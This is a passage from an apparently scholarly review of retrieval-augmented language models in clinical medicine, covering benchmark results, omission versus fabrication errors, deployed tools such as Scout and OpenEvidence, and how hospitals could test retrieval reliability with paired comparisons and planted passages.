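The two kinds of retrieval differed more on the 1,278 *JAMA* case challenges. Compared with no retrieval, conventional retrieval lowered the accuracy of all four models tested, while enhanced retrieval raised it by 5.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.5 for Llama-3.1-70B and 2.0 for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 scored highest without retrieval, at 85.4%, compared with 84.4% with enhanced retrieval and 80.4% with conventional retrieval.

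Experts traced the evidence again for Llama-3.1-8B on a small sample of these cases. Among the top eight passages, precision rose from 41.7% with conventional retrieval to 53.7% with enhanced retrieval, and coverage rose from 33.6% to 41.1%. Still, 36.3% of the passages the model cited with enhanced retrieval were irrelevant. Enhanced retrieval found nothing relevant in 6 of 27 cases, compared with 5 for conventional retrieval.

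Reformulation can narrow the search to a wrong first diagnosis. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, but the model's first answer favoured parvovirus B19, so the system searched for evidence about parvovirus and found none about ehrlichiosis. Doctors make the same mistake when they settle on a diagnosis too early and then look up only that disease.

The dermatology test used real patients' records. It included only the two Llama models because hospital rules allowed only models that the hospital could run itself. Llama-3.1-8B's first suggestion matched a documented diagnosis in 44.2% of the 2,019 cases without retrieval, 52.4% with conventional retrieval and 54.7% with enhanced retrieval. Llama-3.1-70B's first suggestion matched in 58.7% of cases without retrieval and 64.0% with enhanced retrieval, while conventional retrieval made little difference.

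Two dermatology residents also reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's suggestions for 40 of these patients without knowing how the system had produced them. At least one of the top three diagnoses was appropriate in 29 cases without retrieval, 30 with conventional retrieval and 34 with enhanced retrieval. But the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases in all three conditions. The sample is too small to rule out that retrieval makes such omissions more or less common, but it does show that the list of diagnoses can improve on average without a fall in dangerous omissions.

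A system can also condense the passages instead of only discarding some. In early tests of the system in *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), raw passages distracted the model that did the reasoning. The developers added a step that turns 16 passages into five to eight points of evidence.

### Deciding whether to search at all

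When a filter rejects every passage, the effect is the same as not using retrieval. Adaptive retrieval determines before the search whether retrieval is needed, which saves time and avoids exposing the model to distractors.

In *ICA-RAG*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2025) use the amount of useful information in the patient's record to decide whether to search for documents. A small classifier labels each sentence as critical to the diagnosis (1 point), useful for a search (0.5) or unimportant (0.1), and the system averages the points. A record with two critical sentences, three useful ones and five unimportant ones scores (2 + 1.5 + 0.5) / 10, or 0.4. If the score is above a threshold, the model diagnoses the patient directly. Otherwise, the system searches with the critical and useful sentences, and the model discards documents that conflict with the patient's findings.

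To train the classifier, the team deleted one sentence at a time from records that a language model had diagnosed correctly, and labelled a sentence critical if deleting it made the diagnosis wrong. In records the model had misdiagnosed, they counted a sentence as useful if searching with it found a document on the right disease.

They tested the system on three sets of Chinese patient records with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives F1 scores for the diagnoses.

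| Method | CMEMR | ClinicalBench | CMB-Clin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt without retrieval | 48.8 | 38.5 | 54.8 |
| Best method that always searches | 49.1 | 39.3 | 51.8 |
| ICA-RAG | 50.9 | 40.8 | 53.5 |

On all three sets, ICA-RAG beat the methods that always search, but on CMB-Clin a good prompt without retrieval beat ICA-RAG. When the researchers made ICA-RAG search for every patient in CMEMR, its score fell to 48.1, slightly below the best prompt without retrieval. Retrieval was therefore worthwhile on CMEMR only because ICA-RAG skipped some searches.

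The published thresholds can't be quite right. According to the paper, the system skips the search when a record scores above 0.3, yet in one of the paper's examples a record scoring 0.47 triggers a search. The system is also supposed to issue a warning when a score is below 0.1, but 0.1 is the lowest score that the stated weights allow. Anyone reusing the method would need to choose new thresholds.

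The score also measures only how informative the record is, not whether the model has the relevant medical knowledge. That may work for diagnosis, where a clear set of findings often points to one disease. But the record of the woman on warfarin could contain every relevant detail, and the model might still need a guideline to determine how far to lower her dose.

A more common approach is to search only when the model seems unsure. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three exams. The study measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most probable options. It used AUROC to measure how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly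 chosen wrong one, so a useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Exam | Accuracy without retrieval | Change with retrieval | AUROC | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | +2.4 | 0.78 | 23 | 17 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 80.8% | −1.4 | 0.89 | 11 | 13 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | +11.2 | 0.51 | 66 | 13 |

Confidence was informative on the two easier exams, where retrieval made little difference, but useless on MedXpertQA, the hardest, where retrieval helped most. Four other measures of confidence, including asking the model how sure it was, also failed there, and no statistical correction helped. The last two columns don't quite match the changes in accuracy. On MedXpertQA, for example, they imply a gain of 10.6 points, but accuracy rose by 11.2.

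A score of 14.8% is not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. Many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, which no measure of confidence can identify. But five newer models answered between 30.5% and 57.5% of a sample of MedXpertQA questions correctly, so luck doesn't explain their results. The AUROC of their self-rated confidence ranged from 0.41 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Plus.

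She and colleagues conclude that always searching is safer unless developers have checked the model's confidence on the kind of question it will face. That advice fits Qwen2.5-32B, the only model whose accuracy with retrieval is reported. The paper gives the five newer models' accuracy only without retrieval, so it can't show whether they would benefit from always searching. GPT-5.4's loss on the *JAMA* cases suggests that some strong models would not.

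### Searching against the likeliest mistake

Contrastive hypothesis retrieval always searches, but tries to avoid passages that support a tempting wrong answer. Byeolhee Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Ruling Out to Rule In*, modelled it on how doctors rule out similar diseases. A language model writes one paragraph arguing for the likely answer (the target) and another describing the most plausible wrong answer (the mimic). The system then scores each passage by its cosine similarity to both:

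score = similarity to target − λ × similarity to mimic

The weight λ is normally 1. Suppose one passage has a similarity of 0.80 to the target and 0.75 to the mimic, while another has 0.70 and 0.40. An ordinary search with the target would rank the first passage higher. Subtracting the similarity to the mimic gives the first a score of 0.05 and the second 0.30, so the second passage, which better separates the two answers, ranks first.

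In one exam question, an antiviral drug relieves a man's Parkinson's symptoms, and the model must name it. Searching with the target alone returned reports that included drugs that cause such symptoms, and the model chose ribavirin, a well-known antiviral. The mimic paragraph described viral brain infections that resemble Parkinson's disease. Subtracting it returned passages on amantadine, an antiviral that also treats Parkinson's, and the model answered correctly.

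The table gives average accuracy on three sets of questions. The middle column shows results for an earlier method that searches with imagined answers but has no mimic.

| Model answering | Search with the question | Search with imagined answers | Target minus mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 47.7% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 48.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.9% | 54.7% | 68.1% |

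The method had the highest average score for all three models, but the study has no baseline without retrieval, so it can't show that searching this way is better than not searching. The weakest scores are also suspiciously low. Llama-3-8B with ordinary search got 41.8% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get about 50%. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the hypotheses after seeing the answer options, so some of the gain over ordinary search may come from the larger model's knowledge. The comparison with imagined answers is fairer because Qwen2.5-72B wrote those too.

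Subtraction backfires when the right answer and the mimic usually appear together. In one question about which immune signal makes cells switch to producing a certain class of antibody, the answer was IL-4 and the mimic was IL-13, which the same papers often discuss. Penalising IL-13 also removed good evidence about IL-4, and the model answered IL-13. Byeolhee Kim and colleagues therefore made λ smaller when the two hypotheses are similar. The simplest version, which sets λ to 1 minus their cosine similarity, raised Llama-3-8B's average from 55.0% to 59.1%, and the best of three versions reached 59.8%.

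The method could also worsen an error like the one in the ehrlichiosis case. If the model took parvovirus as its target and ehrlichiosis as the mimic, the system would push the right evidence further down the list. A wrong target does less harm when the mimic is not the right answer. In a question about the risks of the cancer drug tamoxifen, the model wrongly took weakened bones as the target and problems in the womb as the mimic, but the search still found passages on blood clots, the correct answer.

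### Why the strongest models gain least

Kim and colleagues found that retrieval helped weak models most and made the strongest do worse. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found nearly the opposite on exam questions. Averaged over their four stores, retrieval lowered the scores of the three small models by about 3 to 5 points and those of the two large models by 1 to 2. The results are easier to reconcile if we separate a model's room for improvement (how many questions it gets wrong without retrieval) from its susceptibility to distraction (how often retrieved text spoils an answer it would have got right).

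Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, combines the two in a formula, which in words is:

change in accuracy = (share wrong alone × share of these corrected) − (share right alone × share of these spoiled)

The break-even formula earlier split questions by whether the search had found the evidence. This one splits them by whether the model already knew the answer. Pandey applied it to small models and general-knowledge questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.5% of the questions correctly by itself. Ordinary retrieval corrected 8.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 51.2% of its right ones:

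0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3 points

This model's score had plenty of room to improve but still fell, because the model was so easily distracted. It gained only 4.2 points even when given a passage known to contain the answer. Scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, which probably makes the drop look larger than it was.

A strong model can lose accuracy from retrieval without being more distractible than a weak one, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. Suppose that conventional retrieval corrected 11% of every model's wrong answers and spoiled 5.5% of its right ones. The formula would then predict a gain of 2.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and a loss of 2.6 for GPT-5.4, exactly as in the nine-model table, and would come within 1.7 points of the actual change for each of the other seven models. The pattern therefore doesn't require strong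 models to be more distractible, though other combinations of rates could produce the same totals, so the nine models may still have differed in distractibility.

In the counts from She and colleagues, retrieval corrected between 11% and 17% of Qwen2.5-32B's wrong answers on each of three exams, which also suggests room for improvement. Retrieval helped far more on MedXpertQA mainly because the model had 426 wrong answers to correct there, compared with 139 on MedQA and 96 on MMLU-Pro.

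In the study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, the five models scored within about 11 points of each other without retrieval, so their room for improvement varied much less. Mistral-7B had the most room to improve but lost the most, so it must have been worse at using the passages or more easily distracted by them. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B took some of the same exams in both studies. In the study where they started lower, conventional retrieval raised the 8B model's MedMCQA score from 52.8% to 62.0% and the 70B model's from 67.8% to 70.4%. In the other study, PubMed passages lowered their MedMCQA scores from 80.8% to 75.9% and from 81.0% to 79.8%, respectively. The studies used different question samples, prompts and stores, but the much higher starting scores left far less to gain.

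Larger models tend to be less susceptible to distracting text, but not reliably. Lee and colleagues compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that distractors generally lowered the larger models' scores less, although this benefit levelled off, with almost identical results at 14 and 32 billion. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports that larger models in one family were better at resisting meaningful but misleading text, yet more prone to copy words that had no bearing on the question. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that distraction increased with size across 20 models from four families, but it measured how much a passage raised the probability of other responses on a similar topic, not how many answers were wrong. In the test with 20 unrelated documents, the large models' scores fell at least as low as the small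 ones'.

*MAM-AI* (2026) also found that the net harm to performance from retrieved text grew with model capability in tests of a tool for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. But how much a model can improve also depends on the questions. On questions that guidelines don't cover, GPT-5.2, which is far stronger than Llama-3.1-8B, gained 21 points from a single case report. A strong model has probably learned in training that co-trimoxazole strengthens warfarin's effect, so a textbook passage saying so would add little. But the system has to retrieve the woman's latest results for the model to take into account how her INR has changed since she started the antibiotic.

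## Studies on hospital records and in clinics

If a search misses a patient's latest INR, the advice about her warfarin may still read well and cite every source correctly, and her doctor would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* that missed information of this kind will limit clinical tools more than invented information will.

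Errors fall into two types. A precision error is a statement about the patient that the record doesn't support, such as a mention of a bleed that never happened. A recall error is the omission of an important fact that the record contains. It occurs either because the search fails to return the fact or because the model receives it and leaves it out.

Their argument depends on how people catch each type of error. A doctor can catch an invented bleed by following the link to the source note, although Roberts and colleagues concede that few users check. An omission has no link to follow, so the only complete check is to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. They also expect search to improve more slowly than language models, because most research goes into the models. In a 2020 competition to search papers on COVID-19, a basic system from the 1960s won the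 first round, though modern methods were clearly ahead by the third.

The article offers little data. Its lead author had interviewed eight clinicians, who all raised invented information as a concern. None had thought seriously about omissions until asked. The authors say they know of no large study of the harm omissions do. Such a study is hard to run because counting what a search missed requires knowing everything it should have found.

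### Writing the questions from the facts

Cahoon and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the facts. For their benchmark, BRIE, a language model turns a patient's old notes into individual dated facts and removes duplicates. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads those facts with the note a doctor wrote when admitting the patient, and writes questions the doctor might have had, with answers that use only the earlier facts. The admission note shows what mattered for that patient, but the systems being tested can search only earlier notes.

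Fifteen physicians reviewed 675 questions, with two physicians assigned to each, and judged 83.7% of the questions clinically relevant. The team kept 508 relevant questions whose answers at least one reviewer fully accepted. Requiring both reviewers to accept the answer would have left only 308. The team attributes most of the disagreement to preferences about detail, but the disagreement still makes the answer key less certain.

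Nine models answered the questions, each using up to five strategies. Two strategies filled the prompt with the most recent notes without searching, one up to the model's own limit and the other up to 180,000 tokens. Two others retrieved 50 chunks, about 50,000 tokens, one by BM25 and the other by vector search. In the fifth, an agent ran keyword searches and opened notes. The table shows fact recall, the percentage of the reference answer's facts that appeared in the model's answer.

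| Model | Recent notes, to the model's limit | Recent 180,000 tokens | BM25 | Vector search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 79.7 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 74.8 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 75.8 | |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 74.7 | 74.6 | 67.3 | 76.4 | |
| Kimi K2.6 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 75.2 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 69.6 | 64.4 | 72.5 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 67.1 | 75.3 | |
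| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.3 | 67.9 | 61.7 | 71.2 | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.3 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 74.9 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 42.5 | 43.2 | 50.0 | 61.7 | |

Even the best combination left out a fifth of the facts. The models invented facts much less often. In a sample of 50 questions, an automated check found support in the record for 99.2% of the facts in their answers. But the check might pass a true result attached to the wrong admission. For a patient with a kidney infection, a model reading recent notes confused separate admissions and missed the culture report that identified the bacterium.

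Models omitted information far more often than they invented it, as Roberts and colleagues predicted. The results give less support to their account of where omissions come from. For 445 of the 508 questions, all the evidence lay within the last 180,000 tokens, so most models had it in the prompt and still left much of it out, which even a perfect search would not have prevented. Vector search also did as well as or better than the recent notes for eight of the nine models, and it beat BM25 for every model by 8 to 12 points. This suggests that search has improved more than Roberts and colleagues allow for.

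Some apparent omissions are differences of interpretation. A question about a patient's "history of pancreatitis" could refer to the latest episode or all of them. When physicians approved alternative answers for a sample of questions, and the team scored each reply against the answer it matched best, recall rose by 12 points. This scoring is generous because adding alternative answers can never lower a reply's score. BRIE gives every fact the same weight, so its scores don't measure how many of the omissions would matter to a patient.

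### Facts from several visits

With every strategy, recall was lower on questions that joined facts from different visits than on questions that a single source could answer. The gap was 12 points when the models read recent notes up to their limits, 13 with vector search and 20 with the agent, which the team ran only with the two Claude models. Most of the gap is present without any search, so it probably comes from the reading, where the model has to work out which of many scattered notes matter and how they fit together. Search can widen the gap because a note needed to connect two others may not resemble the question.

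One patient who had received a stem cell transplant from a donor came in with a worsening rash on the face, which raised concern that the virus behind chickenpox and shingles had spread through the body. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read recent notes and were asked about the patient's earlier rashes and how they had been treated. All three left out that earlier treatment with clotrimazole and metronidazole had helped, and that the patient's chronic rash depended on the dose of ponatinib, a leukaemia drug. GPT-5.4 didn't connect the rash with ponatinib at all. The missing facts would help a doctor tell the old rash from a new infection, but checking every statement in the three answers would not have revealed the omissions.

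### What the last 180,000 tokens leave out

Cutting the notes off at 180,000 tokens lowered the average across the nine models only slightly, from 69.7% to 69.2%, partly because six of the models could hold little more than that, or even less. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could hold over 900,000 tokens, lost 1.9 and 3.8 points.

The loss was concentrated in the 63 questions whose oldest evidence lay further back. Recall on these questions was 25 points lower than on the rest with the cut-off, and 16 points lower when each model filled its own window. The search strategies showed no significant drop. One question was about how doctors had planned to manage a patient's atrial fibrillation when it first appeared. GPT-5.4 could not find the note because it was too old to fit in the model's window. A hospital that tested its system only on average recall would probably miss this weakness,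 which would most affect patients with the longest histories.

Search is also much cheaper. At the prices Cahoon and colleagues used, filling Claude Opus 4.7's context window cost about $5.00 per question, while using 50 retrieved chunks cost about $0.25.

### Shortening the record itself

Medical records are long partly because their coded entries use many tokens to express a single idea, such as "ICD-10 I21: Acute myocardial infarction" for a heart attack. One patient's record can contain thousands of these entries. Kaul, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ways of dealing with this in *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records*. Their benchmark, PopMedQA, gives a model the coded records of 10 to 50 artificial patients at once, usually between 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. In one task, the model searches recent emergency visits for a group of patients who share severe vomiting or diarrhoea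 and an unusual rash. The model has to compare patients with each other, so it can't solve the task by reading one record at a time.

The standard prompt replaced each code with a shortened description. Kaul and colleagues also tried bare codes, which are shorter but which models often don't recognise, and a codebook that defined each code once and then referred to it by number. Neither clearly helped. Compressing the prompt by turning the text into images or having a small model shorten it made results worse, partly because the models stopped following instructions. Agent systems that split up the work did worse or cost too much to justify. Models trained for medicine had no clear advantage over general ones. Of the changes tested, only letting the model reason at length before answering helped on average.

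The study measured these effects by how often one version beat another, which doesn't show how many more answers were right. The artificial records also contain errors, and one published example lists a body temperature of 37 °C under the code for a thyroid hormone test. Doctors also seldom need to compare fifty patients when treating one. Even so, choosing which notes to include seems safer than compressing all of them, because compression failed here, while in BRIE vector search cut the average prompt by 69% with little or no loss of recall.

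### An app for midwives in Zanzibar

Retrieval can also lower the quality of answers, but it may still be worth using if users can check the sources. *MAM-AI* argues this for an Android app designed for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, where internet access is unreliable. The app runs Gemma 4 E4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the device. It gives the model the three closest passages from 87 guideline documents and has no access to patients' records.

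On HealthBench, which has open-ended health questions and marking criteria written by physicians, retrieval lowered the 4B model's score by 0.01 and a 33B model's score by 0.10. The best models of around 30 billion parameters scored 0.26 to 0.27 without retrieval, so a loss of 0.10 is large. On 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, the 4B model's answers contained 32.8% of the key facts without retrieval and 27.9% with it.

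*MAM-AI* attributes this loss mainly to the small model's poor use of the retrieved passages. A better embedding model raised the share of relevant passages on the Kenyan cases from 27% to 40%, but the answers did not improve. The paper also reports that the guidelines contained something relevant for 96.5% of these cases, a figure based on the pooled top 20 results of seven search methods. The app gives the model only three passages, and fewer than half of those were relevant. Poor retrieval may explain more of the loss than the paper suggests.

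The app cannot reliably determine when to skip retrieval. In a test with another small model, Gemma 3n, skipping it on the right questions would have raised the share of key facts from 29.7% to 35.4%, but the similarity scores predicted which questions those were no better than chance.

The paper's chief reason for keeping retrieval is that a clinician can check each claim against the cited guideline. It also argues that retrieval makes confident invention less likely and can supply a local protocol or dose the model never learned. The results give these reasons only partial support:

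- **Checking.** No nurse or midwife has used the app in practice, because a planned field study did not go ahead, and no clinician has reviewed its answers. Whether users would check the guidelines, and catch mistakes when they did, is unknown.
- **Safety.** About 16% of the answers to the Kenyan cases were potentially harmful both with retrieval and without it. When the model received passages chosen for their relevance, only 3.3% of its answers contradicted them or added unsupported claims. That is encouraging for occasions when the search works, but the test had no condition without passages.
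- **Local detail.** The evidence is one pair of questions about the same pregnant patient. Described as having "severe nausea", she got an answer that named suitable drugs. Described as having "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy, she got "an antiemetic". The passages clearly shaped the answers, but the drug names were not local knowledge, and the pair doesn't show what the model would have answered alone.

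### What happens when doctors check

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested the value of checkable sources more directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw an answer and its sources from CORA, a retrieval system running the open model Llama 4 Scout. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

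Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table shows how their behaviour varied with their view of the sources.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

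Looking at the sources was useful overall, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most reviewers saw a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. But it gave little protection when a wrong answer came with a convincing source. The numbers in that row are small, and the sources may not have caused all 15 of those reversals, since a physician who already found CORA persuasive may have read its sources generously. Even so, the result weakens the other half of Roberts and colleagues' argument, that links to sources are a workable, if imperfect, defence against precision errors. A link helps only if the reader can see that the source doesn't justify the conclusion.

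The study can't show how much of the 11.8-point gain came from retrieval, because the physicians never saw answers from the same model without it. Any competent second opinion might have helped. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes two randomised trials of physicians using GPT-4. GPT-4 raised scores on decisions about treatment and care by 6.5 points in the trial with 92 physicians, but made no clear difference to diagnostic reasoning in the trial with 50.

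Chanda and colleagues compared models with and without retrieval when no physician was involved. On questions drawn from case reports published after the models' training, GPT-5 improved from 77.1% to 80.5% and the much weaker Gemma 3 from 37.5% to 60.2%. These figures cover only the 44% of questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient. They therefore compare h with the baseline in the break-even formula and exclude failed searches, which a clinic would also have to deal with.

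### Tools in daily use

The best randomised evidence comes from a trial of a tool that searches the patient's own record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, which Duke University's health system built and runs. Scout answers questions about one patient, links each claim to its source and does not recommend treatment. In the trial, held across seven specialties in late 2025, clinicians worked for one period with Scout and one without, in random order. Scout cut the time per task by 37.6%. Evaluators who did not know which results came from Scout rated Scout's results no worse for accuracy and relevance, and better for completeness.

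BRIE measures a tool's omissions against a list of everything it should have found, but in a hospital the alternative to the tool is usually a busy clinician, who also misses things. The completeness result suggests that Scout missed less than clinicians did, although an evaluator could overlook the same buried note. A manual review of 187 of Scout's claims found no fabrications, which is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6%.

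Over 11 months, 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks. Of the users the team could follow for six months, 46% were still active in the sixth. Because a search of the whole record cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days, Duke replaced the all-time option with a two-year window between May and July 2026. After that, a doctor who wanted to know why a patient had stopped a drug five years earlier could find the reason through Scout only if someone had copied it into a newer note. BRIE's results suggest that a cut-off harms answers to this kind of question the most.

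OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from medical journals and other literature, is far more widely used. *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence* reports that it receives over one million queries a day. According to *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), its chief executive calls it a search engine, with sources for every query. A systematic review of 11 early studies, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, found that it avoided fabricated citations and did best on questions that guidelines cover, but its accuracy varied in complex cases.

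Two larger comparisons from 2026 had opposite results, according to a vendor's blog post, iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*. In one, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence on exam questions, HealthBench and 100 real queries from physicians. In the other, 149 physicians graded answers to 620 queries that users had put to OpenEvidence, and OpenEvidence did better. Both compared whole products, which may differ in their underlying models and instructions as well as in what they retrieve, so neither measures the effect of retrieval. The randomised trial PRECISE will test physicians' decisions with OpenEvidence, but according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence’s PRECISE Trial*, it is a simulation and does not measure patient outcomes or actual harm.

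None of these studies gave clinicians the same model with and without retrieval. That comparison would be fairly easy to set up for questions of medical knowledge. It makes little sense for questions about a patient's own record, since a model without access to the record can't report the patient's last INR. For those questions, researchers would need to compare different ways of searching the record and follow patients to find out whether the facts a tool missed harmed them.

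## How reliability should be measured

A hospital will usually have to choose a retrieval system before anyone has followed patients to see whether the system helps them. The hospital can still test how often retrieval improves an answer, how often it makes one worse, and how much harm the worsened answers could do. Few published studies measure all three.

### What studies measure now

The fullest account of current practice is *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a review by Zhao, Miao and colleagues published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in August 2026. It covers 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care, dating from January 2024 to mid-May 2026.

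| What the studies measured or reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Automated scores, such as accuracy or word overlap | 117 of 157 (74.5%) |
| Ratings by people | 94 of 157 (59.9%) |
| How far those people agreed | 26 of 94 (27.7%) |
| Quality of the retrieved items, separately from the answer | 47 of 157 (29.9%) |
| Safety or harm | 45 of 157 (28.7%) |
| Whether the retrieved text supports the answer | 41 of 157 (26.1%) |
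| Ratings by a language model | 41 of 157 (26.1%) |
| Safeguards against that model's bias | 15 of 41 (36.6%) |
| Whether cited sources exist and support the answer | 12 of 157 (7.6%) |
| Handling of conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 (5.7%) |

In the 110 studies that did not assess the retrieved items, failed searches can't be distinguished from poor use of good results. Only 17 studies involved intended users or real care, and only three of those examined a system in routine use. The reviewers could count only what the papers reported, so some studies may have done more. Zhao and colleagues also did not record whether a study had a no-retrieval baseline or repeated its runs, so their review can't be used to determine how many of the 157 studies could show what retrieval added.

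### The same questions with and without retrieval

A test should start by measuring the model without retrieval, using the same answer format and marking. Without this baseline, a weak retrieval system can look good because the model is strong, as with GPT-5.4 on the *JAMA* cases.

Evaluations should also compare answers with and without retrieval question by question, because an average hides changes that cancel out. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right without retrieval. Retrieval then corrects its answers to 6% of all the questions and makes its right answers wrong on another 4%. Accuracy rises by only two percentage points, to 82%, although 10% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

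| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 1,490 | 78 |
| Wrong without retrieval | 118 | 274 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but 78 answers that were right are now wrong. If each question were about a different patient, 78 people would get worse advice than the same model would have given without search. The testers should read those 78 answers, since they may have something in common that the developer can fix, such as long records or an outdated guideline.

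### How many questions a test needs

McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether a paired difference like this could be due to chance. It uses only the questions whose result changed, and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than would be expected by chance.

The number of questions an evaluation needs depends on the standard error of the gain in accuracy. If each corrected answer scores +1, each broken answer −1 and each unchanged result 0, the average score is the gain, 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average, 0.10 − 0.0004 ≈ 0.10, so the standard error of the gain over n questions is about √(0.10 / n).

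A result is significant at the usual 5% level if the measured gain is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured gain will pass that mark 80% of the time if the true gain is another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The true gain must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors:

0.02 = 2.80 × √(0.10 / n)

n = 2.80² × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960

One in five tests of this size would still miss the gain, and the exact form of McNemar's test needs slightly more questions. Without pairing, detecting the same gain would take far more questions, about 6,000 answered with retrieval and a different 6,000 answered without it. Detecting a gain of 1 point with the same share of changed answers would take four times as many paired questions.

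Agent Hospital's first test had only 72 questions. At the same rates, about seven answers would change, and the result would be significant only if all seven changed from wrong to right.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one patient's record carry less information than ten about different patients, because one badly filed note can lead to wrong answers on all ten. Yang and Wu's 200 test situations came from only 50 patients, so they estimated margins of error by resampling whole patients rather than individual situations.

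### Choosing k on separate questions

The baseline is the result for k = 0. The test should also include several larger values, such as 1, 5, 10 and 20, because the best k differs between models and because the way accuracy changes with k helps to diagnose problems. If accuracy is still rising at 20, the search is probably ranking needed evidence too low. If it falls after the first passage, the extra text is probably distracting the model.

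Developers should choose k on one set of questions and report accuracy on another set that shares no patients with the first. Tuning k on the test questions inflates the score, as happened with Agent Hospital.

Some test questions should also stay secret. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, deliberately exposed two models to the public part of their benchmark. Both then scored almost perfectly on those questions but not on the private ones, so a much higher score on the public questions suggests that a model has seen the answers.

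### Planting bad items

A system may seldom retrieve an outdated guideline or two conflicting sources when answering ordinary test questions, so its average accuracy is a poor measure of how it handles them. Testers should plant such passages and compare each answer with the system's answer to the same question when it is given clean passages. The tests for the woman on warfarin might look like this.

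| Planted item | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The INR range for patients with mechanical heart valves | Give the same advice as before |
| Outdated | A superseded edition of the atrial fibrillation guideline, with and without the current one | Follow the current edition, or warn that it has only the old one |
| Conflicting | A past case in which the doctor raised the dose after starting the same antibiotic | Point out the conflict, and defer if the evidence doesn't settle it |

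A model could pass the first test by ignoring everything it retrieves, so the set needs some questions where the retrieved text is right and the model's built-in knowledge is wrong, such as questions about a recommendation that changed after its training.

Reliability tests should also vary the patient's description. Wu and colleagues wrote ten variants of each of their 100 cases, changing details that should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants, but performance dropped less for four commercial retrieval tools for clinicians than for general models.

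### Repeated runs and retesting

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so comparing one run with retrieval to one run without it is misleading. Suppose the model is right half the time on 157 of the 1,960 questions, with or without retrieval. The comparison would show about 39 corrected answers and 39 broken ones on those questions, even though retrieval had no effect on them. Half of the 78 broken answers could be such noise.

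Testers should run every question several times both with and without retrieval and compare how often the model answers each one correctly. Comparing two runs without retrieval shows how many answers change by chance. Repeated runs also identify patients for whom the model's advice varies from run to run, which is a fault even when average accuracy is good. They don't replace a larger set of questions, because they only give more information about the same cases.

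A test result applies only to the system tested. A new model may handle 20 passages worse than the old one, a new embedding model will retrieve different passages, and after an update the store may hold both the old and new editions of a guideline. Zhao and colleagues point out that two similar-looking systems can behave differently because of unreported differences in their documents or indexing. A hospital should record the version of each part and rerun the tests whenever one changes. A store of past cases or lessons may grow every day, so it also needs tests on a fixed schedule.

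### Weighting errors by harm

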